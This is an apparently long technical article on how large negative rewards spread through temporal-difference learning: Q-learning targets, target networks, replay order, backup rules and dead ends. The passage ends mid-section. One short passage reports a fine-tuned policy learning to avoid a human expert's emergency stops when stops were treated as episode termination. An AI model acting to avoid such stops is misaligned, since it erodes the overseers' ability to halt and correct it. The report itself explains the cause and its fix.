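# How very large negative rewards propagate through temporal-difference learning

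## How a penalty enters a learned value function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more numerical reward. Designers want the agent to avoid some outcomes altogether, such as a robot falling over, a car hitting a pedestrian or a motor overheating. They often mark such an outcome with a catastrophe penalty, a negative reward far larger in size than the ordinary ones (−1000, say, where a normal step gives a reward between −1 and 1). Usually they also end the episode (one run from a starting situation to a stop) at that point.

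An agent may receive a penalty many steps after the mistake that caused it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a family of methods that Sutton introduced in 1988, handles this delay by training each prediction on the one that follows it. The penalty's effect therefore spreads backward through the agent's estimates one step at a time.

### A corridor with a cliff

A corridor that ends at a cliff illustrates all the parts of the problem. The agent's state, meaning everything about the present situation that matters for what comes next, is its distance from the edge (1, 2, 3 or more). In each state the agent has two actions, moving toward the cliff and moving away from it. Moving toward the cliff from state 1 takes the agent over the edge, gives a reward of −1000 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to pick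 an action in each state.

The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The corridor has a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a common setting. An agent that walks straight off from state 3 receives rewards of 0, 0 and −1000, so its return is 0.99² × (−1000) = −980.1. An agent that turns round and stays away has a return of 0.

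The action-value function Q(s, a) gives the expected return for taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Q* is this function for the best possible policy. In the corridor, Q* is −1000 for stepping off and 0 for everything else, because after any other step the agent can still avoid stepping off. The learner starts with guesses, such as all zeros, and has to correct them from experience.

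### One update

One way to correct a guess is to wait until the episode is over and compare the guess with the return that actually followed. A TD learner does not wait. After a single step it forms a TD target out of the reward it has just observed and its own estimate of what comes next. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the target is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Using a current estimate inside the target for another estimate is bootstrapping. The gap between the target and the old estimate is the TD error, δ = y − Q(s, a), and the update closes a fraction α of that gap:

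Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

The fraction α is called the step size, and the rule that turns the next state's action values into one number is called the backup. Q-learning uses a max backup, which takes the highest of those values. Expected Sarsa, a close relative, uses an expectation backup, which averages the values, weighted by how likely a policy is to choose each action.

At the cliff the episode ends, so there is no future reward to estimate and the target is the reward alone, y = r. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) gives both forms of the target in its algorithm for the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play Atari games from the screen image. Code usually switches between them by multiplying the bootstrapped term by (1 − done), where "done" is 1 at a true ending and 0 otherwise. *Stochastic Decision Horizons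 for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as standard practice.

So the target for stepping off is exactly −1000, whatever the learner currently estimates for the rest of the corridor. No other entry in the table has a target free of guesswork. With a step size of 0.1 and all estimates at zero, the first three falls go like this:

| Fall | Old estimate | Target | TD error | New estimate |
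|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1000 | −1000 | −100 |
| 2 | −100 | −1000 | −900 | −190 |
| 3 | −190 | −1000 | −810 | −271 |

Each fall moves the estimate a tenth of the remaining distance to −1000, so after n falls it is −1000 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). A learner that updates only on fresh experience has to fall again for each update. *Trial without Error* (2017), which studies human overseers who block an agent's catastrophic actions, makes the general point that an agent with only the penalty to guide it cannot reach zero catastrophes, because it must try the catastrophic actions to learn that they are penalized.

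### When the episode goes on

Suppose instead that the simulator charges −1000 and then puts the agent back at state 3. The target becomes −1000 plus 0.99 times the estimated value of state 3, and the value of stepping off now depends on what the agent does next. If it keeps walking toward the cliff, it falls every third step, and the value of stepping off under that policy is −1000 / (1 − 0.99³), or about −33,700. (If it walks away after the first fall, the value is still −1000.)

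A harsher design keeps the agent in the catastrophic state permanently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) analyses a setting in which an unsafe state leads only back to itself and gives a reward of −C at every step. The value of that state is −C / (1 − γ). With C = 1000 and γ = 0.99, this is −100,000, a hundred times the one-off penalty.

Repetition can make even a small penalty severe. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a jump gives a reward of 1 but lands the agent in a trap, where every further step gives −1. In the paper's version, a time limit stops the penalties early. Without one, at γ = 0.99, the trap has a value of −100 and the jump −98. When a designer sets a penalty of −1000, the steps that follow can therefore change its total size by two orders of magnitude.

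Experimenters often cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps so they can start the next one. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on a widely used programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, separates this truncation, which depends on elapsed time, from termination, which depends on the state the agent has reached. The remaining value is 0 after termination, but after truncation the target keeps its bootstrapped term because the agent could have gone on collecting rewards. Pardo and colleagues call treating the two alike a common mistake, and its effect can be large. They trained a simulated hopping robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and with the bootstrapped term kept at time-outs, it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

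A catastrophe that ends an episode should be logged as a termination. If the code logs a fall from a cliff as a truncation instead, the target becomes −1000 plus 0.99 times the estimated value of the state at the bottom. No step starts from that state, so no update corrects the estimate. This mistake does no harm in a table initialized to zero, but a neural network may output almost any number for a state on which it has never trained.

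Ending an episode also affects the return by removing the rewards that would have followed. If each ordinary step gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an endless future is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so termination lowers the return by about 100 before the designer adds any penalty. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports an example in which a policy was fine-tuned while a human expert could press an emergency stop. When every stop was treated as termination, the policy learned to avoid stops even though the reward in the fine-tuning objective was always zero, and its success rate at the task collapsed. The remedy was to treat a stop as a truncation and keep the next state in the update.

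Ending the episode can benefit the agent when ordinary steps have negative rewards. At −1 per step, an endless future has a discounted value of −100, so the agent does better by going over a cliff that gives −50 and ends the episode. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) warns that when rewards are negative and the penalty is too small, the agent may violate the motor's limits on purpose to end the episode. The same paper notes that a penalty of zero is sufficient when rewards are positive. In the corridor, all rewards other than the −1000 are 0, so termination by itself neither helps nor hurts the agent, and any negative state value must have come from the −1000.

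### Why the number is large, and why it is finite

The usual argument for a large penalty is that no later gain should outweigh a catastrophe. *Trial without Error* uses a penalty much larger than the greatest total discounted reward an episode can offer, so causing a catastrophe to get more reward is never rational. Ending the episode after a catastrophe serves the same aim, because the agent can then earn no further reward.

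How large is large enough? Thomas and colleagues derive an answer for deterministic environments. Some states are dead ends: the catastrophe has not happened yet, but every available action leads to it sooner or later, like a car already too fast to stop before a pedestrian. Let H be the greatest number of steps that a dead end can last. Every safe action then has a higher optimal value than every unsafe one if

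C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards. The proof compares the best that can happen on the way to the catastrophe (top reward for H steps, then −C for ever) with the worst that can happen to an agent that stays safe (the lowest reward for ever). Take rewards between 0 and 1, H = 10 and γ = 0.99. The bound comes out at about 0.106 per step, which is worth roughly −10.6 as a lump sum. A one-off −1000 would be nearly a hundred times more than this argument needs.

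Designers seldom have the numbers needed for that calculation. *ROSARL* (2023), a paper on finding the smallest penalty that still yields safe policies, notes that this penalty depends on the size of the environment, and also uses a measure of how much the agent's actions control what happens. The agent usually knows neither at the start. The theory in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires a sufficiently large penalty multiplier, but the learner cannot know its exact value. In practice, one can estimate the multiplier from experience, set it by a rule of thumb or make it very large. The last option takes the least work, which is probably why round numbers like −1000 are so common.

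An infinite penalty would break the arithmetic. The first fall would send the estimate to minus infinity. At the second fall, the TD error would be minus infinity minus minus infinity, which is undefined, and a computer would store "not a number" in the table. An infinite penalty would also make small and large risks indistinguishable. With a penalty of −1000, the expected penalty is −10 for a 1% chance of falling and −500 for a 50% chance, whereas with an infinite penalty both are minus infinity.

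Some learners never receive the large negative reward. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards during training, turning every positive reward into 1 and every negative one, even −1000, into −1, so that they could use one step size for games with very different scores. They acknowledged that the agent could then not distinguish rewards of different sizes. *Trial without Error* reports this problem in Space Invaders, where clipping ruled out any penalty larger than the total return. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a workaround that treats the loss of a life as a terminal state, so that the forfeited rewards act as the deterrent.

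### From a table to a network

The corridor has few enough states that a table can hold a Q value for each state and action. There are too many possible camera images for a table, so a learner that takes images as input uses function approximation, in which a formula with adjustable parameters, now usually a neural network, computes Q for any input. The table or network that holds the value estimates is called the critic. A network uses the same parameters for every state, so an update at the cliff can also change the value of a safe state. This effect is called spillover.

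An on-policy method learns the value of the policy that generates its data, including its random exploratory moves. An off-policy method learns the value of one policy from data generated by another. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of always taking the best action, even though the agent sometimes acts at random.

Off-policy methods can store past transitions in a replay buffer and update on random samples from it. One fall in the buffer can then be used in many updates, so the learner does not need a new fall for each row of the table above. But the buffer has a limited size, and Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) argue in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that large negative rewards do not solve the problem for a typical DQN, because once the catastrophic episodes have dropped out of the buffer, the updated Q-function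 stops discouraging a return to those states.

Many deep RL algorithms also compute their TD targets from a target network, a delayed copy of the critic. Some keep the copy frozen between periodic updates so that the target does not shift with every training step, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Others move the copy a small fraction of the way toward the critic at each update; Thomas and colleagues give 0.5% as a typical rate. Target networks are a precaution against the "deadly triad" of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which together can make value estimates diverge.

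After three falls in the corridor, the critic's value table has −271 in one entry and zero in all the others. State 2 never produces the −1000 reward directly, so the cliff can affect its value only through the estimates at state 1. The remaining questions are how fast the penalty spreads from there, which states it reaches, how it affects states that should not be penalized, and whether learning stays stable while such a large value propagates.

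## How fast and how far a penalty travels backward

In the corridor, an agent at state 2 can still turn round, so whether the −1000 counts against state 2 depends on the backup rule. Speed and reach are easier to see without that choice. Suppose the floor slopes so steeply that every action takes the agent one step closer to the edge. Every state is then a dead end, and a maximum and an average over its actions give the same number. The true value at distance d from the edge is

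Q(d) = −1000 × 0.99ᵈ⁻¹

### Reach

On this forced path, discounting alone limits how far the penalty reaches. The value is −990 at state 2, −914 at state 10 and −370 at state 100, and it halves about every 69 steps. The penalty is 1000 × 0.99ᵏ at k steps before the final step, and it first drops below 1, the size of an ordinary reward in many tasks, at k = 688.

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), which extended DQN to 49 Atari games, used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout. The agent chose an action on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second, so 688 steps is about 46 seconds of play.

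The size of the penalty has little effect on this distance. Raising it tenfold, to −10,000, adds only 229 steps. The discount factor matters much more. A −1000 penalty shrinks below 1 in magnitude after 66 steps at γ = 0.9 and after 6,905 steps at γ = 0.999. Raising γ is therefore a more effective way to make a catastrophe affect decisions made long before it than increasing the penalty.

### One transition per update

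These are the final values. Suppose a learner reaches them by replaying one stored episode that starts at state 10 and ends over the edge, with a step size of 1 so that each update copies its target exactly. If it replays the ten transitions in the order they happened, the first nine updates copy zeros and the tenth writes −1000 at state 1. The second pass writes −990 at state 2, and state 10 gets its value on the tenth pass, after about 90 updates. If the learner replays the episode in reverse, it needs only ten updates.

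Updating transitions in random order is no faster on average than updating them in forward order. To carry the penalty back to the start, the learner has to draw the last transition, then later the one before it, and so on. In a ten-transition episode, it takes ten draws on average to get each one. An episode of length n therefore needs n updates in reverse order and about n² in random order.

Lee, Choi and Chung (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update*, give a small example that uses a reward instead of a penalty. Their chain has four states, and the stored episode has five transitions because the agent doubles back once. Backward replay finds the best path after 5 updates, whereas uniform random sampling needs more than 40 to find it with near certainty. A penalty would propagate by the same arithmetic along a path where the agent has no choice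 of action.

DQN sampled at random to break the correlation between consecutive samples, which can bias a network's estimates. Earlier work typically used replay to speed up the backup of rewards, according to Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*.

Step sizes below 1 slow things down further, because each update passes on only a fraction of the news. Suppose the agent slides from state 10 over the edge again and again, and the learner updates each state once per fall, in the order visited, with a step size of 0.1. The estimates then develop as follows:

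| Falls | State 1 | State 5 | State 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −651 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| 50 | −995 | −546 | −22 |
| 100 | −1000 | −938 | −501 |
| True value | −1000 | −961 | −914 |

The table follows an exact formula. After m falls, the estimate at distance d is the true value times the probability of getting at least d heads in m tosses of a coin with a 10% chance of heads. The estimate for state 10 therefore takes almost 100 falls to get halfway to its true value, while the estimate for state 1 takes 7.

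Updating the states in reverse order carries the penalty to every state in one pass, but a small step size still makes it negligible a few steps back. With a step size of 0.1, one backward pass leaves values of −100 at state 1, −9.9 at state 2 and −0.98 at state 3. For this reason, Lee and colleagues set the step size to 1 within the backward pass of their tabular method.

### The delay from a target network

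A target network also slows the penalty's spread. In the 2015 version of DQN, Mnih and colleagues computed targets from a copy of the network, which they refreshed at a fixed interval. State 1's value can start falling immediately, because its target is the reward alone. State 2's value can't start falling until the first refresh, because until then the copy still has a value of zero for state 1. State 3 needs two refreshes, and state 10 needs nine.

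With an interval of 10,000 updates, that is 90,000 updates. Roderick and colleagues point out that the original DQN code made one update for every four environment steps, so 90,000 updates correspond to 360,000 steps of experience, or nearly seven hours of game time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that implementations may count the interval in environment steps or in gradient steps, and at DQN's rate these differ by a factor of four.

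Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, put this on a formal footing for tables. They treat each interval between refreshes as one approximate step of value iteration, the classical procedure that recomputes every state's value from its successors' old values. The largest error then obeys

new error ≤ γ × old error + fitting error

where the fitting error measures how far the updates in that interval fell short of their targets. On the slope, with perfect fitting, the worst error starts at 1000 and shrinks by 1% per refresh. It drops below 1 after 688 refreshes, the same number as before, because each refresh corrects one more state. At 10,000 updates each, this takes almost 7 million updates.

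Perfect fitting is an optimistic assumption for a large replay buffer. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard Atari setup, in which the buffer holds a million transitions and each is replayed only eight times on average before it drops out. If the target network is refreshed every 10,000 updates, the buffer turns over in 25 refresh intervals, so a given transition is replayed about once every three intervals. In a rough calculation for a table, the penalty from a single fall travels back about seven transitions before the episode leaves the buffer, even if each replay corrects its estimate completely.

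For copies that move gradually, Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual rule:

θ_target ← τ θ_critic + (1 − τ) θ_target

where θ stands for the network's parameters. At τ = 0.005 the copy is an average of past critics whose mean age is about 200 updates, so each transition adds a lag of about 200. Nine of these lags come to 1,800 updates, a fiftieth of the 90,000 above, plus whatever time the critic needs to fit its targets.

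Designers accept the delay because it is meant to make learning more stable. *Human-level control* explains that an update that raises the value of one state often also raises the value of the next state, and therefore the target. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says the delay breaks this feedback loop, or at least makes oscillations less likely. In experiments by Weissmann and colleagues on a small grid world and on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, training sometimes failed entirely with short intervals, while with long ones it was slow but successful.

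Under their theory, intervals should grow during training, in proportion to γ raised to the power −2n/3 after n refreshes. At γ = 0.99, the interval doubles about every 103 refreshes. This is sensible for the accuracy of the final values but awkward for rare catastrophes, because a penalty that the agent first meets late in training would spread more slowly than one it meets early.

Recent work tries to reduce the trade-off. *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2025) replaces the periodic copy with a target that follows the critic continuously by gradient descent, so there is no interval to tune. Pleiss and colleagues keep the target network but draw more transitions than they need and train on those where the old copy and the current critic agree most closely. They report a median gain of 38% in peak score on ten Atari games, for less than 4% more computing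 time.

On the slope, their method would avoid some wasted work. Just after the critic learns −1000 at state 1, the old copy still gives a target of 0 for state 2, while the current critic would give −990. Their alignment score for this transition is one half, which puts it behind transitions whose corrections both networks support. But the targets come from the old copy, so the penalty still moves back one transition per refresh.

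Pleiss and colleagues also list methods published between 2019 and 2024 that reportedly work without a target network, including alternative update rules and streaming algorithms, though they add that target networks remain the standard choice. Removing the target network eliminates the nine waits. As soon as an update sets the value of state 1 to −1000, the next target for state 2 is −990. The penalty still moves only one transition per update, so the order of updates again limits how fast it travels. A streaming learner uses each transition once, as it arrives, so it updates states in forward order and would need another fall for every step back, unless its updates reach more than one state at a time.

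### Longer returns and eligibility traces

A multi-step return does reach more than one state at a time. Instead of bootstrapping after one step, the learner adds up n observed rewards first:

y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a′)

If the episode ends within those n steps, the bootstrapped term drops out. With n = 5, the targets for states 1 to 5 contain the −1000 directly, so these states need no refresh, while states 6 to 10 need one. In general, a state at distance d needs ⌈d/n⌉ − 1 refreshes (rounding d/n up), so for state 10 a five-step return cuts the delay from 90,000 updates to 10,000. When the agent can choose its actions, a drawback of large n is that the return also includes penalties caused by the agent's own exploratory actions.

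Lee and colleagues measured the benefit in mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, where the agent saw its coordinates as images of handwritten digits. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1000 and bumping into a wall gave −1, so the task is roughly the catastrophe problem with the signs reversed. After 100,000 training steps, they divided the length of each agent's path by the length of the shortest path. With walls on 20% of the cells, the median ratio was 9.25 for one-step DQN and 2.24 for a version with n equal to the episode length. With walls on half the cells, the medians were 16.62 and 3.12.

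An eligibility trace has a similar effect without requiring a fixed n. The trace is a fading record of recently visited states. Each TD error updates all of these states at once, with weight (γλ)ᵏ for a state k steps back, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and the step size of 0.1 from the table above, the first fall lowers the estimate at state 10 by 35, compared with 22 after 50 falls without traces.

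Eligibility traces need transitions in sequence, so they are poorly suited to a replay buffer sampled at random. Retrace(λ) adapts them to off-policy data, and Lee and colleagues included it in their Atari comparison.

### Replaying whole episodes backward

Episodic backward update samples a whole episode from the replay buffer and computes its targets from the last transition to the first, so each target already includes the one after it. The penalty can therefore cross the entire episode in one pass, without waiting for the target network to update.

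With a neural network, the pure version was unstable. Consecutive Atari frames differ by a few pixels, so their estimates move together, and taking a maximum at every step compounded the overestimates. Lee and colleagues therefore mixed the new target with the old estimate, using a weight β that they call the diffusion factor and set to 0.5 for Atari.

The mixing removes much of the speed gain. On the slope, starting from zero estimates, a pass with β = 0.5 produces targets of −1000, −495 and −245, multiplying by 0.495 at each step. The target for state 10 is −1.8 instead of −914, and the penalty falls below 1 in magnitude 10 steps before the end instead of 688. Later passes make up the difference, but they again depend on refreshes of the target network.

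The method still did well on 49 Atari games. The scores below are normalised so that random play is 0% and a human tester 100%:

| Method | Training frames | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10 million | 134.0% | 40.4% |
| Prioritised replay | 10 million | 156.6% | 40.9% |
| Retrace(λ) | 10 million | 93.8% | 42.0% |
| Backward update, β = 0.5 | 10 million | 253.6% | 51.6% |
| Backward update, adaptive β | 20 million | 348.0% | 92.5% |
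| DQN | 200 million | 241.1% | 93.5% |

Backward updates matched the mean score of DQN with a twentieth of the data. But a few games can dominate the mean on this benchmark, and the median at 10 million frames rose only from 40% to 52%. The adaptive version trains eleven learners with different values of β and periodically copies the best one. In Breakout it behaved like β = 1 for about the first 5 million frames and later settled near 0.5, which fits the idea that fast propagation helps most while the estimates are still mostly uninformative.

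### Replaying the surprising transitions

Schaul and colleagues' prioritised replay still replays single transitions but draws some more often than others. In its proportional variant, the chance of drawing a transition is proportional to (|δ| + ε)^0.6, where δ is the TD error when the transition was last replayed and ε is a small constant. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this rule to train language models.

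A transition with a new catastrophe penalty has by far the largest TD error in the buffer. If its error is 1000 and the other million transitions have errors around 0.1, prioritised replay draws it about 250 times as often as uniform sampling would. In batches of 32, this means once every 124 updates instead of once every 31,250. Prioritised replay also scales down the updates from over-sampled transitions, correcting for the extra draws partly at first and fully by the end of training. The full correction cancels the extra frequency on average, so prioritisation increases a penalty's effect most early in training.

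All this concerns the last step before the cliff. The transition one step earlier, from state 2 to state 1, had a TD error of zero when the learner last replayed it. The buffer keeps that error until the next replay, even after the value of state 1 has dropped to −1000. Schaul and colleagues saw an extreme form of this problem in a greedy version that always replays the transition with the largest error. If all estimates start at zero, unrewarded transitions go to the bottom of the queue and stay there until the other errors fall below numerical precision. They avoided this by starting with random estimates.

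Prioritised sweeping, an older method, does not have this gap. Whenever a state's value changes, the method raises the priority of every state that can lead there, in proportion to the change and to the probability of the transition (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). On the slope, this reproduces the backward order automatically, but it requires a model of the environment. Schaul and colleagues describe a variant that needs only the buffer and adds the TD error of each replayed transition to the priority of the one before it. With a target network, however, this boost can come too early, because if the learner replays the predecessor before the next refresh, it computes an error of zero and lowers the priority again.

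Schaul and colleagues first tested prioritised replay on the Blind Cliffwalk, a chain of up to 16 states where one wrong action ends the episode and only one transition in the buffer has a reward. The order of replay changed the number of updates needed by several orders of magnitude. The gains on Atari were smaller but still large. DQN's median score over 49 games rose from 48% to 106%, and learning was about twice as fast overall. In the shorter runs of Lee and colleagues, prioritised replay added almost nothing to the median score.

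None of the Atari figures involves a reward like −1000, because the standard setup clips rewards and TD errors to the range from −1 to 1. In the example above, clipping would cut the advantage of the penalised transition from 250-fold to fourfold. The case for using prioritised replay to spread catastrophe penalties therefore rests more on how it works than on direct measurement.

### States that look safe in the meantime

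Until the penalty has propagated back to an action, the critic overestimates that action's value. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions at the top of the slope. One gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 10, and the other gives 0 and ends the episode safely. The true value of the first action is about −903, but with one-step targets and a periodic refresh, its estimate stays near +1 until the tenth refresh. Until then, an agent that picks the action with the higher estimate slides off the edge every time.

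At 10,000 updates per refresh and four environment steps per update, this goes on for 400,000 steps. Each trip takes 11 steps, so the learner falls more than 36,000 times after it has recorded −1000 at the edge. Five-step returns would reduce this to about 7,000. These figures are for a tabular learner; a neural network may react sooner, since neighbouring states share parameters.

The usual diagnostics would not reveal the problem. The estimate next to the cliff is correct, and the TD error at the fork is close to zero because the stale target matches the stale estimate. The bound that Thomas and colleagues derived for the size of the penalty does not help at this stage, because it compares optimal values, which the learner does not have yet. Raising the penalty to −10,000 would not help either, because the penalty would still take ten refreshes to reach the fork.

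## Which states inherit the penalty under maximum and expected backups

The original corridor is level, so the agent can turn round at any distance from the edge, unlike on the slope. How far the −1000 penalty spreads therefore depends on the backup rule. A max backup confines it to one table entry, while an expectation backup spreads it to every state, in amounts that depend on how often the agent moves at random.

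### One safe exit stops the maximum

Suppose the learner has already recorded −1000 for stepping toward the cliff from state 1, while moving away still has a value of 0. The agent now steps from state 2 to state 1. The Q-learning target for this step is

y = 0 + 0.99 × max(−1000, 0) = 0

so the estimate for the step stays at 0. More updates do not change this, and neither does a larger penalty, because the maximum never selects the bad action. The finished table therefore equals Q*, with −1000 for "toward" at state 1 and 0 everywhere else. Write V(d) for the value of the state at distance d, which under a max backup is the value of its best action. Then V(d) is 0 at every distance, including 1.

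These values are correct for an agent that always takes a highest-valued action, but they give it no reason to stay far from the penalty. At state 2 and beyond, both actions are worth 0, so the agent may move up to the edge and back indefinitely.

### Averaging over the agent's own random moves

Learners often explore with an ε-greedy policy, which picks a random action with probability ε (the exploration rate) and the highest-valued action otherwise. In the corridor, half of the random picks are "away", so at ε = 0.1 the agent steps toward the cliff 5% of the time. An expectation backup includes these steps, which contribute 0.05 × (−1000) = −50 at state 1. This slightly lowers the value of state 1, which slightly lowers the value of state 2, and so on down the endless corridor.

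Let q be the chance of moving toward the cliff and p = 1 − q the chance of moving away. From distance 2 onward, each state's value is the discounted average of its neighbours' values:

V(d) = γ [q V(d−1) + p V(d+1)]

State 1 fits the same equation if the far side of the edge counts as a state 0 with V(0) = −1000/γ, because the discount then cancels and leaves −1000. Now try a solution that shrinks by a constant factor r with every step from the edge, V(d) = V(0) rᵈ. Substituting it and dividing by the common factor gives a quadratic:

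pγr² − r + qγ = 0

One root is greater than 1. It would make the values grow without limit as the agent gets further from the cliff, which is impossible, since no return in the corridor is worse than −1000. The other root lies between 0 and 1, so the answer is

V(d) = (−1000/γ) rᵈ, with r = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ)

The value of r is about 0.052 for ε = 0.1 and about 0.868 for a policy that picks both actions equally often. The table compares the resulting state values with those on the slope.

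| Distance | Max backup | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | Random policy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −52.6 | −176 | −876 | −1000 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.7 | −31 | −760 | −990 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.14 | −5.3 | −660 | −980 |
| 10 | 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | −244 | −914 |

At ε = 0.1 the value shrinks about twentyfold per step, because the agent needs one more net mistake to fall for each extra step of distance. Under the random policy the decline comes from discounting alone. A randomly wandering agent in this corridor falls with probability 1 wherever it starts, so without discounting every state would be worth −1000. But the fall takes so long that the discounted penalty is below 1 by distance 49. On the slope it doesn't drop below 1 until distance 689.

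The size of the penalty matters much more under an expected backup than under a maximum backup. Suppose the agent can collect a one-off reward of 10 by stepping from state 2 into state 1. Under Q-learning, collecting it has the higher value whether the penalty is −100 or −1,000,000, because the maximum backup is computed as if the agent will then turn round. Under an expected backup with ε = 0.1, the risk of stepping into state 1 is worth −52 if the penalty is −1,000, so the agent does not collect the reward. If the penalty is −100, the risk is worth only −5.2, and the agent collects the reward.

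### Dead ends

A max backup passes the penalty back when every available action is bad. Suppose the corridor slopes over its last three states, where the agent can't turn round, and is level from state 4 onward. States 1, 2 and 3 then have values of −1000, −990 and −980, and "toward" at state 4 has a value of 0.99 × (−980), or about −970. State 4 stays at 0 because the agent can turn round there. The penalty therefore shrinks by only 1% per step through the states with no escape, and stops at the first state where the agent can avoid it.

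*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studies tasks with many dead ends. In these tasks, the environment signals a catastrophe when the agent enters it but gives no signal at a dead end, which may come much earlier, so the learner has to find dead ends through its backups.

A follow-up on intensive-care patients gives exact value bounds. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, use a reward of −1 for entering a bad terminal state, 0 for everything else and no discounting. The optimal value of a dead end is then exactly −1, however many steps remain. For any action,

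−Q*(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

where P_D is the probability that the action leads into a dead end and F_D the probability that it leads straight to the bad outcome. M_D is the probability that the bad outcome happens later by chance, despite the best possible actions. The sum is therefore the lowest probability of a bad outcome that the agent can achieve after taking action a. An action has a value of −1 only if it leads to a dead end or to the bad outcome with certainty, and the paper proves that some threshold strictly above −1 separates these actions from all others.

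The approach was also tested using Q-learning on a small grid with gates for life and death. When the value functions were a little over 90% trained, a threshold of −0.7 marked the boundary correctly for most states.

Discounting blurs the boundary between dead ends and safe states somewhat, because it shrinks the penalty more in a long dead end than in a short one. If a dead end lasts at most H steps, the size of its discounted penalty is at least γᴴ⁻¹ times that of the full penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) uses this bound as a cut-off and proves that the optimal discounted penalty is 0 wherever the agent can stay safe. It criticises an earlier method for applying the cut-off to the value of the task policy, which can misclassify safe states that the agent has not explored enough. In the level corridor, for example, H = 20 and a penalty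 of −1000 give a cut-off of about −826. State 1 has an optimal value of 0, but its value under a random policy is −876, so the cut-off would wrongly mark it as a dead end.

Ordinary step costs can also distort the ranking of states. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) considers a finite penalty that the agent incurs on reaching a dead end, after which the process stops, and notes that states leading to the dead end may have a higher expected cost than the dead end itself. For example, suppose a state's only action costs 20 and leads to a dead end 99% of the time and to the goal otherwise. With a penalty of 1000, the state's expected cost is 20 + 0.99 × 1000 = 1010, which exceeds the dead end's cost of 1000 even though the state still offers a 1% chance of reaching the goal.

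During learning, a max backup may be slow to reflect a dead end because an untried action keeps its initial estimate. For example, a dead end might have four actions that all lead straight to −1000, each with an initial estimate of 0. After the learner has fully learned three of them, the average of the four estimates is −750, but the maximum stays at 0 until the learner updates the fourth. If a tabular learner trains on a fixed data set that never includes the fourth action, the maximum never drops.

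### Chance in the environment

The maximum is taken over the agent's choices, so it cannot remove randomness that the agent does not control, such as slipping. Suppose the level corridor is icy, and on 5% of steps the agent slides in the direction opposite to its choice. Even under the best policy, which is to walk away from the cliff at every distance, the agent has a 5% chance per step of moving toward the edge. The recurrence is then the same as before, with q = 0.05, and a max backup gives −52.6, −2.7 and −0.14. Expected Sarsa learns the same state values on a dry floor at an exploration rate of 0.1.

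In Fatemi and Killian's notation, with no discounting and a penalty of −1, choosing "away" at state 1 has F_D = 0.05 for an immediate slide over the edge, P_D = 0 because there are no dead ends, and M_D = 0.0026 for a later fall. Choosing "toward" has a value of about −0.95, because a slip keeps the agent from falling one time in twenty. If the agent slipped on only 0.1% of steps, that value would be about −0.999, very close to that of a true dead end. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't limit how close to −1 it has to be.

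The match between the icy floor and the exploring agent is an instance of a general result. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) considers an altered environment that, with probability α, replaces the agent's action with one from a fixed exploration policy. The paper proves that a policy has the same value in this environment as the mixture of the two policies in the original one. So a learner can use a max backup and still account for exploration if it treats its random moves as part of the environment.

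### Cliff walking

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) describes cliff walking as a standard example of the advantage of on-policy methods. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns and must reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between them are the cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, but stepping into the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. There is no discounting. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while the route along the top row takes 17.

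The usual comparison is between Q-learning and Sarsa, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994. Sarsa's target is

y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

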